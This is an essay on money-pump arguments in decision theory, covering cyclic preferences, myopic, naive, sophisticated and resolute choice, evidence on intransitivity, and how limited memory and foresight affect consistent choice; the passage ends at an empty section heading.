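# Money pumps and bounded agents: how limited memory and foresight affect consistent choice

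## The money-pump argument and the agent it assumes

Decision theory studies how an agent ought to choose, given what it wants and believes. Most versions restrict which combinations of preferences an agent may have. One of the oldest restrictions rules out cycles. An agent that strictly prefers A to B and B to C should not also strictly prefer C to A. (Strict preference, written A ≻ B, excludes a tie.) A money-pump argument tries to justify such a restriction by describing what can happen to an agent that violates it. Someone offers the agent a series of trades, the agent wants to make each one, and by the end it has paid for something it could have kept for free.

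Cyclic preferences are the best-known target of money-pump arguments, but Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, also uses them to defend the axioms of expected utility theory, on which an agent ranks uncertain prospects by the utilities of their possible outcomes, weighted by probability. He claims that the arguments succeed for three of the four axioms, including completeness, which requires the agent to rank every pair of options, if only as equally good. For the fourth, continuity, he offers only something that is almost a money pump. A good deal of standard theory therefore depends on these arguments, which assume an agent that knows every offer before the first one arrives and can work out how it will respond to each. Actual agents foresee less and forget things, so it is not obvious that an argument showing the assumed agent to be irrational also applies to them.

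### The dean and the three contracts

The first example appeared in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, a 1955 paper by Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, who credited the idea to Norman Dalkey of the Rand Corporation. Mr. S. can choose one of three jobs: a full professorship at $5,000 (contract A), an associate professorship at $5,500 (contract B) or an assistant professorship at $6,000 (contract C). He prefers A to B because the extra prestige outweighs the small difference in salary, and he prefers B to C for the same reason. But he also prefers C to A, because the $1,000 difference in salary outweighs the difference in rank. He has a plausible reason for each preference, but together they form a cycle: A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A.

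In Gustafsson's retelling the professor already holds contract A when the dean calls him in. For $20, the dean will replace it with C. For another $20 he will replace C with B, and for a third $20 he will replace B with A. After one round the professor has the contract he started with and $60 less, and the dean is nodding towards contract C again. (In the original version the bribe is $25, and the department head begins by selling the associate professorship to a man who would otherwise be an assistant professor.)

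Davidson and colleagues drew a slightly different lesson from the story than the one now attached to it. They held that a rational choice selects an option to which the agent prefers no other. Mr. S. has no such option, because whichever contract he picks, he prefers one of the remaining two. They introduce the bribes only after making this point, and Gustafsson thinks it unclear whether they meant to show that Mr. S. pays for what he could have had for nothing. Gustafsson traces the name "money pump" to a 1965 work by Edwards, Lindman and Phillips. The objection that Mr. S. would always prefer another contract concerns a single choice among three, so it needs no assumptions about foresight or memory. The objection about the $60 concerns a sequence of choices and depends heavily on what he knows about the later steps, since he might well have refused to pay the first bribe if he had foreseen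 the third.

### The Standard Money Pump

Drawing the trades as a decision tree helps show what foresight changes. A decision tree is a diagram that branches wherever the agent's choice or chance can affect what happens next. A point where the agent must choose is called a choice node.

The tree also needs a way to represent the agent's loss. A souring of option A, written A−, is A made worse in one respect that the agent cares about. Money is a convenient example, but an agent with no interest in money isn't irrational to give it away, so exploiting that agent would mean taking something else it cares about. The loss must be small enough that the agent still prefers A− to B. Gustafsson ensures this with a continuity principle, which says that an agent who strictly prefers A to B does so by some margin, so some loss, perhaps a tiny one, would still leave A preferred. Without this principle,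 an agent could have cyclic preferences and avoid being exploited by never accepting a loss to get an option it prefers. If the currency has a smallest unit, he uses a small chance of a loss instead of a small loss.

The agent's preferences are then

A ≻ A− ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A, together with C ≻ A−.

The last of these preferences, C ≻ A−, has to be assumed separately. It doesn't follow from C ≻ A and A ≻ A−, because this agent's preferences are not transitive. But it is plausible that someone who prefers C to A also prefers C to a slightly worse version of A.

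Gustafsson calls the resulting tree the Standard Money Pump. The agent starts with A, and any refusal ends the sequence.

| Choice node | Agent holds | Exploiter offers | Agent refuses | Agent accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C | Ends with A | Goes on to node 2 |
| 2 | C | B | Ends with C | Goes on to node 3 |
| 3 | B | A− | Ends with B | Ends with A− |

The dean took a bribe at every step, whereas here the agent pays only at the last trade. For this argument, exploitation means ending with A− when the agent could have kept A by refusing every offer. An agent that ends with B or C may have other grounds for regret, since it prefers some other option to each of them, but the exploiter has not taken something from it without giving anything in return.

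### Ways of choosing in a tree

A myopic agent treats each choice as if it were the last. At node 1 it compares A with C and takes C. At node 2 it compares C with B and takes B. At node 3 it compares B with A− and takes A−, which completes the exploitation. The professor in the dean's office chooses this way.

An agent that sees the whole tree, and so knows which offers are coming, can still be pumped if it ignores how it will choose later. Such an agent makes what is called a naive choice: at node 1 it surveys all four possible endings, picks one worth having and sets out towards it, without asking whether it will later leave the path. To pick an ending, it needs a rule for choosing among options that form a cycle. The obvious rule, which allows an option only if the agent prefers no available alternative to it, forbids all four. Gustafsson uses a weaker rule, due to Thomas Schwartz, which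 excludes an option only if some single alternative beats it and also beats everything that it beats. At node 1 this excludes only A−, because the agent prefers A both to A− and to B, the one option that A− beats. The agent may therefore aim for B, and it accepts two trades, intending to stop there. But at node 3 only B and A− remain. A is no longer available to exclude A−, so the agent trades again, this time for A−, which it prefers to B.

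An agent that uses backward induction, also known as sophisticated choice, predicts its later choices by starting at the last node and working backwards, then takes those predictions into account when choosing now. In the Standard Money Pump, this reasoning has three steps.

At node 3 the agent would face B and A−. It prefers A−, so it would accept.

At node 2, the agent would therefore end with A− if it accepted B and with C if it refused. It prefers C to A−, so it would refuse.

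At node 1, the agent will end with C if it accepts C, because it would stop there, and with A if it refuses. It prefers C to A, so it accepts.

The agent takes the first trade, turns down the second and keeps C. In the story, the professor accepts the assistant professorship and declines everything after it. He has not paid for something he could have kept for free, and his preferences are still cyclic. Foresight does have a drawback in this case, since the agent prefers B to C but turns B down because it cannot rely on itself to keep it.

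Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, had already described a person in this position, although his subject was saving and spending and his consumer did not have cyclic preferences. The consumer chooses the plan that looks best today, but tomorrow he wants to depart from it. If he recognises this about himself, he can precommit by removing the later options or attaching a penalty to them, as Odysseus did when he had his crew tie him to the mast. Or he can use what Strotz called consistent planning, an early form of sophisticated choice, and look for "the best plan among those that he will actually follow".

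Resolute choice differs from both of Strotz's strategies. A resolute agent carries out a plan it adopted earlier, even where it would choose otherwise if it had not adopted the plan. The tempting option stays open, and the agent declines it. In the Standard Money Pump, a resolute agent could plan at node 1 to accept two trades and stop at B. At node 3 it would follow the plan and refuse A−, although it prefers A− to B. (A plan to keep A does not require resoluteness here, since the first refusal ends the sequence.) Gustafsson distinguishes six accounts of how an agent might be resolute and rejects all of them as replies to money-pump arguments.

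### What the argument takes for granted

Gustafsson himself says the standard version "isn't very convincing". It exploits only agents that fail to think ahead, so he builds other pumps that also exploit agents with foresight. All these pumps share a description of the agent and a standard for judging it, and they rely mainly on five premises.

1. The agent knows the whole set-up before the first offer arrives.
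2. The agent reasons back from the end, predicting its later choices and relying on those predictions.
3. Its preferences stay fixed throughout.
4. Decision-Tree Separability holds: what is rational at a node depends only on what the agent can still reach from it.
5. Exploitation is a sign of irrationality.

Under the knowledge premise, the exploiter must not rely on facts that the agent lacks, because losing to a better-informed opponent is no sign of irrationality. Gustafsson reports a variant from Rachael Briggs in which the exploiter must behave as the agent expects, regardless of who knows more. The two versions can give different verdicts on an agent that has no definite expectations about what it will be offered next.

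Reasoning back from the end requires the agent to be intelligent and to trust its later self, and that trust is sometimes a demanding assumption. In the Standard Money Pump, the agent stops at C because of what it predicts it would do at node 3. Yet by its own reasoning, it could reach node 3 only by mistakenly accepting the trade at node 2. It has to assume that it would choose sensibly even after making that mistake. Gustafsson accepts that rationality does not require such trust after an irrational choice, and he prefers pumps that don't depend on it.

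The money-pump argument needs preferences to stay fixed across the trades. Davidson and colleagues saw from the outset that Mr. S. makes his choices one after another, so each could come from a momentary ranking with no cycle in it. They therefore treated preferences as dispositions that last over a period of time, with particular choices as evidence for them. If Mr. S. had changed his mind about A and C after his first two choices, they would have reconsidered their verdict. Some critics object that an agent may revise its preferences as the trades go on and so avoid the loss. I think Gustafsson can answer simply that if the agent has to give up its cycle to escape the pump, the argument against the cycle has succeeded.

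Defenders of resolute choice usually deny Decision-Tree Separability, the premise that what an agent should do at a node depends only on the part of the tree that remains. At node 3 the agent holds B and can trade it for A−. It held A two trades ago and cannot get A back without the loss, but separability makes that history irrelevant to what it should do now. Naive and sophisticated agents both choose in line with separability, while a resolute agent gives weight to the plan it made at node 1.

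Gustafsson states the last premise precisely in his book, as the Principle of Unexploitability. Suppose an agent knows what decision problem it faces and prefers A to A−. If one available plan amounts to walking away from every offer and leads to A, and another available plan leads to A−, then a rational agent does not follow the second plan. A plan is available at a node only if the agent can follow it intentionally from there, with the intention to carry it through at the nodes along the way. Gustafsson stipulates that every plan in his decision trees is available at every node, which is easy to grant for an ideal agent but is a substantial assumption for one that cannot survey the plan or keep it in mind.

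The argument also relies on the principle that if some possible situation would force an agent with certain preferences to violate a requirement of rationality, then those preferences are irrational in every situation. Gustafsson reasons that whether an agent is rational should not depend on which offers it happens to receive. It therefore doesn't matter that nobody is likely to meet a dean like this one. The argument concerns the structure of the preferences and is not a prediction that people with cyclic preferences lose money.

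### Fixed preferences and consistent choices

People may call an agent "stable" because its preferences stay the same over time or because it carries out its earlier plans. The money-pump argument assumes that the agent's preferences stay the same and tests whether it carries out its plans. In the Standard Money Pump, the naive agent ranks A, A−, B and C the same way at every node, but it still plans to end up with B and then trades B away after getting it.

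Strotz's consumer shows a related gap without cyclic preferences. He gives future satisfactions less weight the further off they are, by a fixed rule that depends only on their distance from the present. As time passes, a given date gets nearer and its weight relative to later dates shifts, so he abandons his plan even though all his expectations about his future desires and means have come true. Strotz proved that this conflict disappears only if the weights have the form k^t, meaning that the consumer discounts all future dates at a constant rate.

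Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, gave the distinction an exact form for dated payments. Let ∼ₜ stand for the agent's indifference when it evaluates payments at time t. Preferences are time invariant if, for all times t and t′ and all delays a and b,

($x at t + a) ∼ₜ ($y at t + b) exactly when ($x at t′ + a) ∼ₜ′ ($y at t′ + b).

Here the payments move along with the moment of evaluation. Preferences are time consistent if the payments keep their dates while only the moment of evaluation moves:

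($x at t + a) ∼ₜ ($y at t + b) exactly when ($x at t + a) ∼ₜ′ ($y at t + b).

A person might always prefer $100 now to $110 in a week, but also always prefer $110 in five weeks to $100 in four. If he chooses the $110 today, then in four weeks he will want to switch, because the $100 will be available immediately and the $110 will still be a week away. Such a person can satisfy the first condition and fail the second.

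Halevy tested first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia with choices of about this size, and had them choose again four or five weeks later. More than half were time consistent. Only about three-quarters of these also had stationary preferences, meaning that at a single sitting their ranking depended on the amounts and the gap between the dates, not on how far away the dates were. Since any two of the three properties imply the third, the remaining quarter cannot have been time invariant. Their attitude to waiting, measured from the present moment, had changed, but they stuck to their earlier choices. So an agent can have either kind of stability without the other.

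Halevy assumes complete and transitive preferences at each date, so his definitions are of limited use for cyclic preferences. Under that assumption, an agent whose ranking of dated payments never changes has no incentive to leave its plan. An agent with cyclic preferences can satisfy the same condition and still have an incentive to leave its plan, because removing A from the available options changes what it finds worth choosing.

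### Three limits on an agent

The five premises assume an agent that has no difficulty seeing, knowing or remembering. An actual agent can have difficulty with any one of these and not the others, and different difficulties affect different premises.

An agent's horizon is the number of successive choice nodes, counting the present one, that it takes into account. A myopic agent has a horizon of one, and an agent that reasons through the whole Standard Money Pump has a horizon of three. An agent with a short horizon may not satisfy the premise that it reasons back from the end, even when the knowledge premise holds. For example, it may have a complete list of the offers but be unable to work through the list before it has to answer.

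An agent may also not know what offers it will receive, in which case the knowledge premise fails. Such an agent could still be a flawless reasoner, able to find the right choice at every node if it were given the decision tree. The professor is in this position if he does not know whether the dean has a second contract to sell.

Finally, an agent may have few memory states. A memory state is one of finitely many internal conditions the agent can be in, and if two histories lead to the same state, the agent cannot tell them apart. This limit relates less directly to the premises. Decision-Tree Separability makes the past irrelevant to what is rational at a node, so an agent that follows it does not need to consult its history, provided it knows which node it has reached. An agent with poor memory may not know this. Memory also matters for the alternative to separability, since a resolute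 agent has to store its plan.

Gregory Dow's *Myopia, amnesia, and consistent intertemporal choice* (1984) defines two of these notions by their effect on choice. In a myopic process, future feasible actions play no role in the current choice, and in an amnesic process, past decisions play none. Dow argued that both are somewhat plausible as models of agents with bounded rationality. An agent with a perfect record of its trades can still be amnesic in this sense if it ignores the record because it accepts separability. An agent with no record has to ignore the past. The two can make the same choice at a given node, but only the first could consult its record if ignoring the past turned out to be a mistake. After one round in the dean's office, the professor again holds contract A. If his memory state registers only the contract in his hand, he cannot tell the fourth offer from the first.

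## How limited processing produces cycles, and what consistency costs

Mr. S. chose by rank when two salaries were close and by salary when they were far apart, so he never had to work out what each job was worth to him overall. An agent short of time or computing power might well choose the same way, so cyclic preferences could be a by-product of saving effort. But consistency can also save effort, because an agent with transitive preferences has less to remember.

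### A rule that produces a cycle

Suppose a shopper is comparing cameras A, B and C, which have quality 1, 2 and 3 and price 1, 2 and 3. If two cameras differ in quality by more than 1, she takes the better one, and otherwise she takes the cheaper one. A and B differ in quality by 1, as do B and C, so she takes A over B and B over C. But A and C differ by 2, so she takes C over A. Her preferences form the cycle A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A.

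Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, called a rule of this kind a lexicographic semiorder. "Lexicographic" means that the agent considers features in a fixed order of importance, much as a dictionary sorts words by their first letter before their second. "Semiorder" means that differences below some threshold count as no difference. His example is an employer who cares most about intelligence but knows that test scores are unreliable. If two candidates' IQ scores differ by more than 3 points, the employer hires the one with the higher score. Otherwise, the employer hires the more experienced one. Tversky noted that Davidson and colleagues had discussed essentially the same example.

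The cycle comes from the threshold. If the shopper let any difference in quality decide, she would rank C over B over A, and she would do even less work because she would never need to look at the prices. A threshold only makes sense if small differences are hard to see or not worth trusting. But two differences that each fall below the threshold can add up to one that exceeds it.

An agent can also get into a cycle without ignoring anything. Tversky compared two ways of evaluating options that have several features. In the first, the agent gives each option an overall score and picks the higher one. This always yields transitive preferences, because the scores are numbers and numbers are transitively ordered. In the second, the agent compares the options one feature at a time and then adds up the advantages and disadvantages. It prefers x to y exactly when

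φ₁(u₁(x₁) − u₁(y₁)) + … + φₙ(uₙ(xₙ) − uₙ(yₙ)) > 0.

Here uᵢ measures the value of an option's i-th feature, and φᵢ determines how much a difference in that feature counts. Tversky thought the second method easier in several respects. Comparing two candidates' intelligence is simpler than judging the combined effect of one candidate's intelligence and emotional stability. Someone choosing between two houses can also let a difference in style cancel a difference in location, and then ask only whether the larger house is worth the extra money.

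Tversky proved that with three or more features, the second method gives transitive preferences only if every φᵢ is linear, so that a difference twice as large always counts twice as much. With two features, the two functions need only be the same except for a change of unit. For example, suppose three options have scores X = (3, 1, 2), Y = (2, 3, 1) and Z = (1, 2, 3). X beats Y by 1 on two features and loses by 2 on the other. If a difference of 2 counts for less than two differences of 1, the agent prefers X to Y. By the same reasoning, it prefers Y to Z and Z to X. The agent uses all the information it has, and its preferences cycle only because it gives large differences slightly less than proportional weight.

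### Do people have cyclic preferences?

Tversky designed his main experiment to produce the pattern. He used five gambles, each offering some chance of a prize and otherwise nothing.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

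The cards gave the prize as a number but showed the chance only as the black part of a disc, so a 25-cent difference in prize was easier to judge than a 1/24 difference in chance. Tversky expected some people to overlook the difference in chance between neighbouring gambles and choose the one with the bigger prize. He expected the same people to choose e over a, because the difference in chance between those two was too big to miss.

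Eighteen Harvard undergraduates attended a preliminary session. Tversky kept the eight who had taken the bigger prize in at least three of the four neighbouring pairs and had also preferred e to a. Each of them came back for five weekly sessions and chose 20 times between the gambles in each of the ten pairs, with unrelated gambles mixed in to make earlier answers harder to remember. People didn't always choose the same way, so Tversky counted x as preferred to y if a person chose it more than half the time. He then tested a condition called weak stochastic transitivity. Writing P(x, y) for the probability of choosing x over y, it requires that

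if P(x, y) ≥ ½ and P(y, z) ≥ ½, then P(x, z) ≥ ½.

Six of the eight people violated the condition, and by Tversky's test the violation was statistically significant for five. His first participant took the bigger prize in 75 to 85 per cent of the choices between neighbouring gambles, but chose e over a 85 per cent of the time. In interviews afterwards, the participants were almost certain their preferences were transitive. One described the lexicographic semiorder quite accurately as his method. When asked whether it could lead to intransitive choices, he said he didn't think so but wasn't sure.

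The result depended a good deal on the spacing of the gambles. When Tversky gave 36 other students a single session, 13 met his screening criterion with the original gambles, but only six did after he doubled the gaps in probability. In a second experiment, students chose between college applicants whose profiles he had fitted to each student's estimated threshold. About 31 per cent of the triples were intransitive. The best-fitting model with weak stochastic transitivity predicted 20 per cent, and the lexicographic semiorder predicted 30 per cent.

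In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober challenged the usual reading of these results. They gave the example of an academic adviser who meets a student three times a week, always at whichever of two proposed places is nearer to where she has just taught. She teaches next to the alumni centre (A) on Mondays, next to the library (B) on Wednesdays and near the coffee shop (C) on Fridays, so her rankings by distance are ABC, BCA and CAB. Over many weeks, she chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. Her choices violate weak stochastic transitivity even though her preferences are transitive every day.

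Regenwetter and colleagues therefore tested whether a person's choices could have come from a changing mixture of transitive rankings. Such a mixture must satisfy, for any three options,

P(x, y) + P(y, z) − P(x, z) ≤ 1.

If each choice follows the current ranking, the probability of choosing x over y, plus that of choosing y over z, minus that of choosing x over z, cannot exceed 1, because any ranking that puts x above y and y above z also puts x above z. The adviser just meets this limit, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. Someone who chose A over B and B over C 90 per cent of the time, but A over C only 70 per cent of the time, would exceed it, since 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, even though those figures satisfy weak stochastic transitivity.

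When Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to Tversky's eight participants, six had choice frequencies that violated the inequality, but only one violation was statistically significant. Iverson and Falmagne had already shown in 1985 that, with the correct statistical distribution, only one of Tversky's violations was significant. Regenwetter and colleagues also repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, using Tversky's gambles at 2007 prices and two new sets. One student violated the inequality significantly in both sets of cash gambles, and nobody did so in the third set, which offered prizes such as sandwiches and film rentals. Chance alone would produce about that many violations.

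Another reanalysis of Tversky's data, by Myung, Karabatsos and Iverson, favoured Tversky's conclusion, although Regenwetter and colleagues object that it left out their mixture model. Their test can also miss cyclic choices. Suppose someone chooses cyclically on a quarter of occasions and otherwise follows a transitive ranking picked at random. She chooses x over y 62.5 per cent of the time, y over z 62.5 per cent of the time and x over z 37.5 per cent of the time. The left-hand side comes to 0.875, so she passes. Regenwetter and colleagues accept that a mixture containing intransitive preferences might fit the data as well, but they argue for keeping the simpler explanation until someone produces a better one.

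The lexicographic semiorder has also described people's choices poorly. Birnbaum (2010) ran three new tests of it with risky choices and found few people whose answers fitted any version. So saving effort with this rule could produce a cycle, but there is little evidence that many people have stable cycles because of it. This weakens the idea that agents with limited processing power can hardly avoid cyclic preferences, though it doesn't affect Gustafsson's argument.

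### When intransitive choice pays

Cyclic choice, even if it is a mistake, might protect against a worse one. In *Economic irrationality is optimal during noisy decision making*, Tsetsos, Moran and colleagues (2016) argue that intransitive choices can improve accuracy and reward when noise in the brain disturbs the decision. They call the mechanism selective integration. It is an early bottleneck that dampens the processing of weaker inputs, according to the abstract of a University of Cambridge talk on the work.

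The options X, Y and Z from above show how this can lead to a cycle. Suppose that in each comparison the lower score on a feature counts for only half. Then X = (3, 1, 2) beats Y = (2, 3, 1), because X gets 3 + 0.5 + 2 = 5.5 and Y gets 1 + 3 + 0.5 = 4.5. Y beats Z and Z beats X by the same margin.

Now suppose that one option is better, say (3, 3, 1) against (2, 2, 2). Halving the lower score in each pair changes the totals from 7 and 6 to 6.5 and 4, so the gap grows from 1 to 2.5. Noise that enters after the agent adds up the scores is less likely to reverse the larger gap. But the bias sometimes favours the wrong option even without noise. For example, (4, 2, 1) has a higher total than (0, 3, 3), but after halving it loses by 5.5 to 6. Whether the bias helps overall depends on how much late noise there is and which options tend to come up. In simulations described in the University of Oxford's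 summary of the research, the bias led to more intransitive choices and also to higher earnings when the decision process was noisy. Tsetsos and colleagues also found that people with more late noise relied more on the bias.

McNamara, Trimmer and Houston argued in 2014 that intransitive choice can also be the best response to a changing environment. The food an animal finds today can be a clue to what it will find tomorrow. Suppose item A provides 5 units of food and takes two days to eat, B provides 4 units and also takes two days, and C provides 3 units and takes one day. An animal that wants as much food as possible over the two days takes A over B. If finding B and C together is a sign that there will be nothing tomorrow, it should take B, since 4 is more than 3. But if finding A and C together is a sign that there will be another C tomorrow, it should take C, because two Cs provide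 6 units, more than A's 5. The animal therefore chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, although each choice maximises its food.

This animal wants food over two days and ranks amounts of food transitively, so it doesn't have cyclic preferences in the sense that matters for the money pump. When it takes C over A, it is really choosing "C today and C tomorrow" over A. An exploiter could trick it by offering it A and C when no second C was coming, but the exploiter would then be using knowledge that the animal lacks, which Gustafsson's version of the argument rules out. The case from noise is harder to explain away because the agent's comparisons are themselves cyclic. In that case, a policy that sometimes produces cycles can do better on average than the alternatives open to a noisy agent, though an agent without the noise would not have this reason to adopt it.

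### Transitive preferences as a way of saving memory

Besides comparing options, an agent choosing from a long list has to keep track of what it has already seen. Salant (2011), in *Procedural Analysis of Choice Rules with Applications to Bounded Rationality*, measures how much memory this takes by modeling the agent as an automaton, a simple machine with a fixed set of memory states that reads the options one by one. After each option, it either stops and chooses or moves to some state (possibly the same one) and reads on. If the list runs out, it has to choose. It can see the current option without using a state, so it needs states only to remember the past. The complexity of a choice rule is the smallest number of states an automaton needs to carry it out.

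Choosing the best of n possible options takes n − 1 states. With four options ranked 4 ≻ 3 ≻ 2 ≻ 1, three states are enough:

| State | Best option so far | On reading 1 | On reading 2 | On reading 3 | On reading 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q₀ | None, or 1 | Stay | Go to q₁ | Go to q₂ | Stop and take 4 |
| q₁ | 2 | Stay | Stay | Go to q₂ | Stop and take 4 |
| q₂ | 3 | Stay | Stay | Stay | Stop and take 4 |

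When the list ends, the agent takes the better of the last option and the one it remembers. Given the list 2, 1, 3, it moves to q₁, ignores 1 and takes 3. It doesn't need a state for option 4, because it can stop as soon as it sees that option. It also doesn't need a separate state for option 1, because any later option will be at least as good.

The simplest rules, which need only one state, are satisficing rules, an idea from Herbert Simon. The agent takes the first satisfactory option, or the last option if none is satisfactory. A satisficer who would be happy with either 3 or 4 takes whichever comes first. Choosing the best option takes n − 1 states, and Salant proved that any rule with fewer states is sensitive to order in this way for some list of only two options.

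An automaton needs at least n − 1 states to carry out a rule that ignores the order of pairs. If it stopped on first seeing a and also on first seeing b, it would choose a from the list (a, b) and b from the list (b, a), so at most one option can make it stop at the start. Now suppose it went to the same state after first seeing a as after first seeing b, and the rule chooses a from the pair. On reading b in that state, it must output a. But then it would also output a from the list (b, b), which doesn't contain a. So every option except at most one needs its own state. Salant also proved that a rule needs more than n − 1 states if it ignores order in lists of any length but doesn't amount to picking the top option of a transitive ranking.

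This means a cycle takes more memory. Suppose the shopper walks along a shelf of cameras, always carrying her current favourite and swapping it whenever she prefers the next one. With a transitive ranking of the three cameras, she needs two states. With her cycle A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A, Salant's method of counting gives four, one for each camera she might be carrying and one for the start, when she is empty-handed. She can't stop at any camera because she may find one she prefers further along, and she can't treat carrying any camera as equivalent to being empty-handed because each camera beats another. The threshold in her rule may have spared her some hard comparisons, but it has doubled the memory she needs.

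Consistent choice also seems to be faster. Michael Mandler's *Rational Agents Are the Quickest* (2015) studies agents who choose by going through a checklist of criteria, and Salant reports its finding that rational agents decide faster than nonrational ones. An agent can rank up to eight options with only three yes-or-no questions, asked in a fixed order, if it keeps only the options that pass each question (or all of them, if none does).

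*Cognitive Equilibrium* (Vartiainen, 2006) reaches a similar conclusion using a model in which the agent considers one option at a time and either accepts it or replaces it with another. Vartiainen calls a strategy simple if the agent's action depends only on the option it is considering. If a simple strategy accepted either of two options, the agent could do better by replacing the less preferred one with the other. A simple strategy that the agent has no reason to depart from therefore accepts only one option. The agent must also prefer that option to every other, or it would sometimes do better to accept the one it was considering. A cycle contains no such option, so an agent can decide by such a strategy from every possible set of options only if its preferences are transitive.

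An agent with cyclic preferences can still settle on an option if it has more memory. In Vartiainen's construction, the agent remembers an option it has settled on and uses it to judge the next. Suppose it has settled on B but is tempted to switch to A, which it prefers. If it did, its strategy would then have it replace A with C, which it prefers to A. But it prefers B to C, so it has no reason to start switching, and it accepts B. The agent has to remember B for this to work, because if it saw only A, it could not tell whether it had just given up B.

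### More options than states

Salant's first result suggests that an agent with little memory should have transitive preferences. But choosing the best of n possible options takes n − 1 states, so choosing the best of a thousand possible flights takes 999. Salant therefore asked how an agent with only K states should choose to maximize its expected utility, assuming that options arrive at random and that the list has the same chance of ending after each option.

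His answer is a form of satisficing whose standard depends on what the agent has seen. The agent picks K − 1 "pivotal" options to remember and starts with a standard. It accepts any non-pivotal option that exceeds its current standard and ignores the other non-pivotal options. When it meets a pivotal option better than the one it remembers, it remembers the new one instead and raises its standard. At the end of the list, it takes the better of the last option and the one it remembers.

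For example, suppose ten options, worth 1 to 10, are equally likely at each step, and each option that arrives has a one in five chance of being the last. An agent with two states does best by remembering option 7. Before seeing the 7, it accepts anything worth 8 or more. Afterwards it holds out for 9 or 10, because it can fall back on the 7. From the list 8, 7, 5 it takes the 8. From the list 7, 8, 5 it passes over the 8 and ends up with the 7, though it would have taken the 8 if that had come last.

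The agent is therefore more likely to choose an option that comes early, and it may choose an option at the end of the list that it would have ignored in the middle. A longer list can also leave it worse off. It takes 8 from the list 8, 5, but only 7 from the list 7, 8, 5. Salant points out that these effects look like biases but result from the best rule available to an agent with so few states.

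In this example, the loss from limited memory is modest. Picking at random would earn 5.5 on average. The best one-state rule earns about 7.41, the best two-state rule about 7.57, and full maximisation, which takes nine states, about 7.93. A single state therefore achieves almost four-fifths of the possible improvement over random choice.

Salant's model assumes that using more states is a burden, and *Complexity and Procedural Choice* (Banovetz and Oprea, 2022) tests whether people treat it as one. Participants chose repeatedly between two "arms", like those of slot machines. Whichever arm a participant tried first paid 65 points every time. The other paid 0, 65 or 100 points, an amount drawn with equal odds at the start and then fixed. After each round, the game had a 10 per cent chance of ending. The best policy is to try the second arm immediately after the first and go back only if the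 second pays nothing. This takes four states if the player picks the first arm at random, but three if she always starts with the same arm, because she doesn't have to remember where she started. Never trying the second arm can take just one state, as can picking an arm at random each round.

In one version, participants had to keep track of their own choices and payoffs, and the experimenters shuffled the keys and screen layout so that participants couldn't use them as reminders. In the other, the computer displayed what each arm had paid once participants had tried it. The versions differed in no other important way. Banovetz and Oprea classed 35 per cent of participants as following the best policy in the first version and 72 per cent in the second. Without the display, participants gave up about a quarter of what they could have earned.

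The gap doesn't come from confusion about the rules, because the figures were still 50 and 85 per cent among participants who made at most one mistake in a quiz on the instructions. The display also changed which version of the best policy these participants used. Without it, three-quarters of those who followed the best policy always started with the same arm, which saved a state without losing points. With the display, 79 per cent of those who followed the policy used the four-state version instead. Carelessness is unlikely to have produced that difference. When Banovetz and Oprea gave participants a distracting second task, the participants took twice as long to decide but did not systematically switch to simpler procedures.

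A state may be burdensome for a reason other than memory. Banovetz and Oprea cite an earlier experiment by Oprea in which showing people the full history did not make them less averse to procedures with many states. People seemed to dislike having to respond to events in many different ways more than having to remember them. An agent with a perfect record of its choices might therefore still prefer a simple rule. The bandit experiment does not directly test transitivity, since everyone in it presumably preferred more points to fewer. Its participants fell short because the procedure for getting more points was too demanding.

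Salant's results also lead one to expect this. Limited memory gives an agent no reason to adopt a stable cycle, which would require more states than a transitive ranking of the same options. But when there are many options, the agent may be unable to act on its transitive ranking, and then its choices will depend on the order in which it meets them. Someone who controls the order can exploit this without finding any cycle in the agent's preferences. In 1981, an internal study at American Airlines found that travel agents booked the first flight on their screens 53 per cent of the time. The airline owned the reservation system that most of them used, so it had reason to care which flight came first. After smaller airlines complained, the US government regulated the display.

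An agent can partly protect itself by reducing the number of options it has to tell apart. If it has a default it is happy to keep, it can ignore everything worse than the default and rank only what remains, which takes fewer states. But if the remaining options still outnumber its states, an agent following the best rule also passes over some options that are better than the default, unless they come last.

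## How far ahead the agent can look

An agent that reasons back from the end escapes the Standard Money Pump because it can end the sequence by refusing a trade. Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) shows that this works against any such pump, however many options the cycle contains and however many rounds the exploiter plans. The agent correctly predicts where each trade will lead, so it never ends up with something it likes less than what it started with, and it stops before completing a single round. But Rabinowicz also found that foresight no longer protects the agent if the exploiter keeps offering trades after the agent refuses.

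### An exploiter who keeps asking

In the Money Pump with Repeated Offers, the exploiter makes exactly three offers. He offers C to an agent that holds A, B to an agent that holds C, and A− to an agent that holds B. If the agent refuses, he makes the same offer again at the next stage. What the agent ends up with therefore depends only on how many offers it accepts:

| Offers accepted | Agent ends with |
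|---|---|
| 0 | A |
| 1 | C |
| 2 | B |
| 3 | A− |

The agent can keep A by refusing three times. (In Rabinowicz's original version the agent pays for every trade, but in this later simplification it pays only at the last one.) Its preferences are the same as before, and it knows the whole set-up, so it reasons backward from the last stage.

No more offers follow stage 3. Whatever the agent holds then, it prefers what the exploiter is offering, so it would accept.

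At stage 2 the agent holds either C or A. If it holds C, accepting would lead to B and then to A−, while refusing would lead to B at the last stage. It prefers A− to B, so it would accept. If it holds A, accepting would lead to B and refusing would lead to C, so it would also accept.

At stage 1 the agent knows that it will accept both later offers whatever it does now. It will therefore end with A− if it accepts the first offer and with B if it refuses. It prefers A− to B, so it accepts, and then makes the other two trades.

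Rabinowicz proved that the same thing happens with any number of options and stages, provided the payments never become large enough to reverse the agent's preferences. If the agent will accept all the remaining offers anyway, accepting the present one moves its final holding one step further round the cycle, which it always prefers.

### Paying to be left alone

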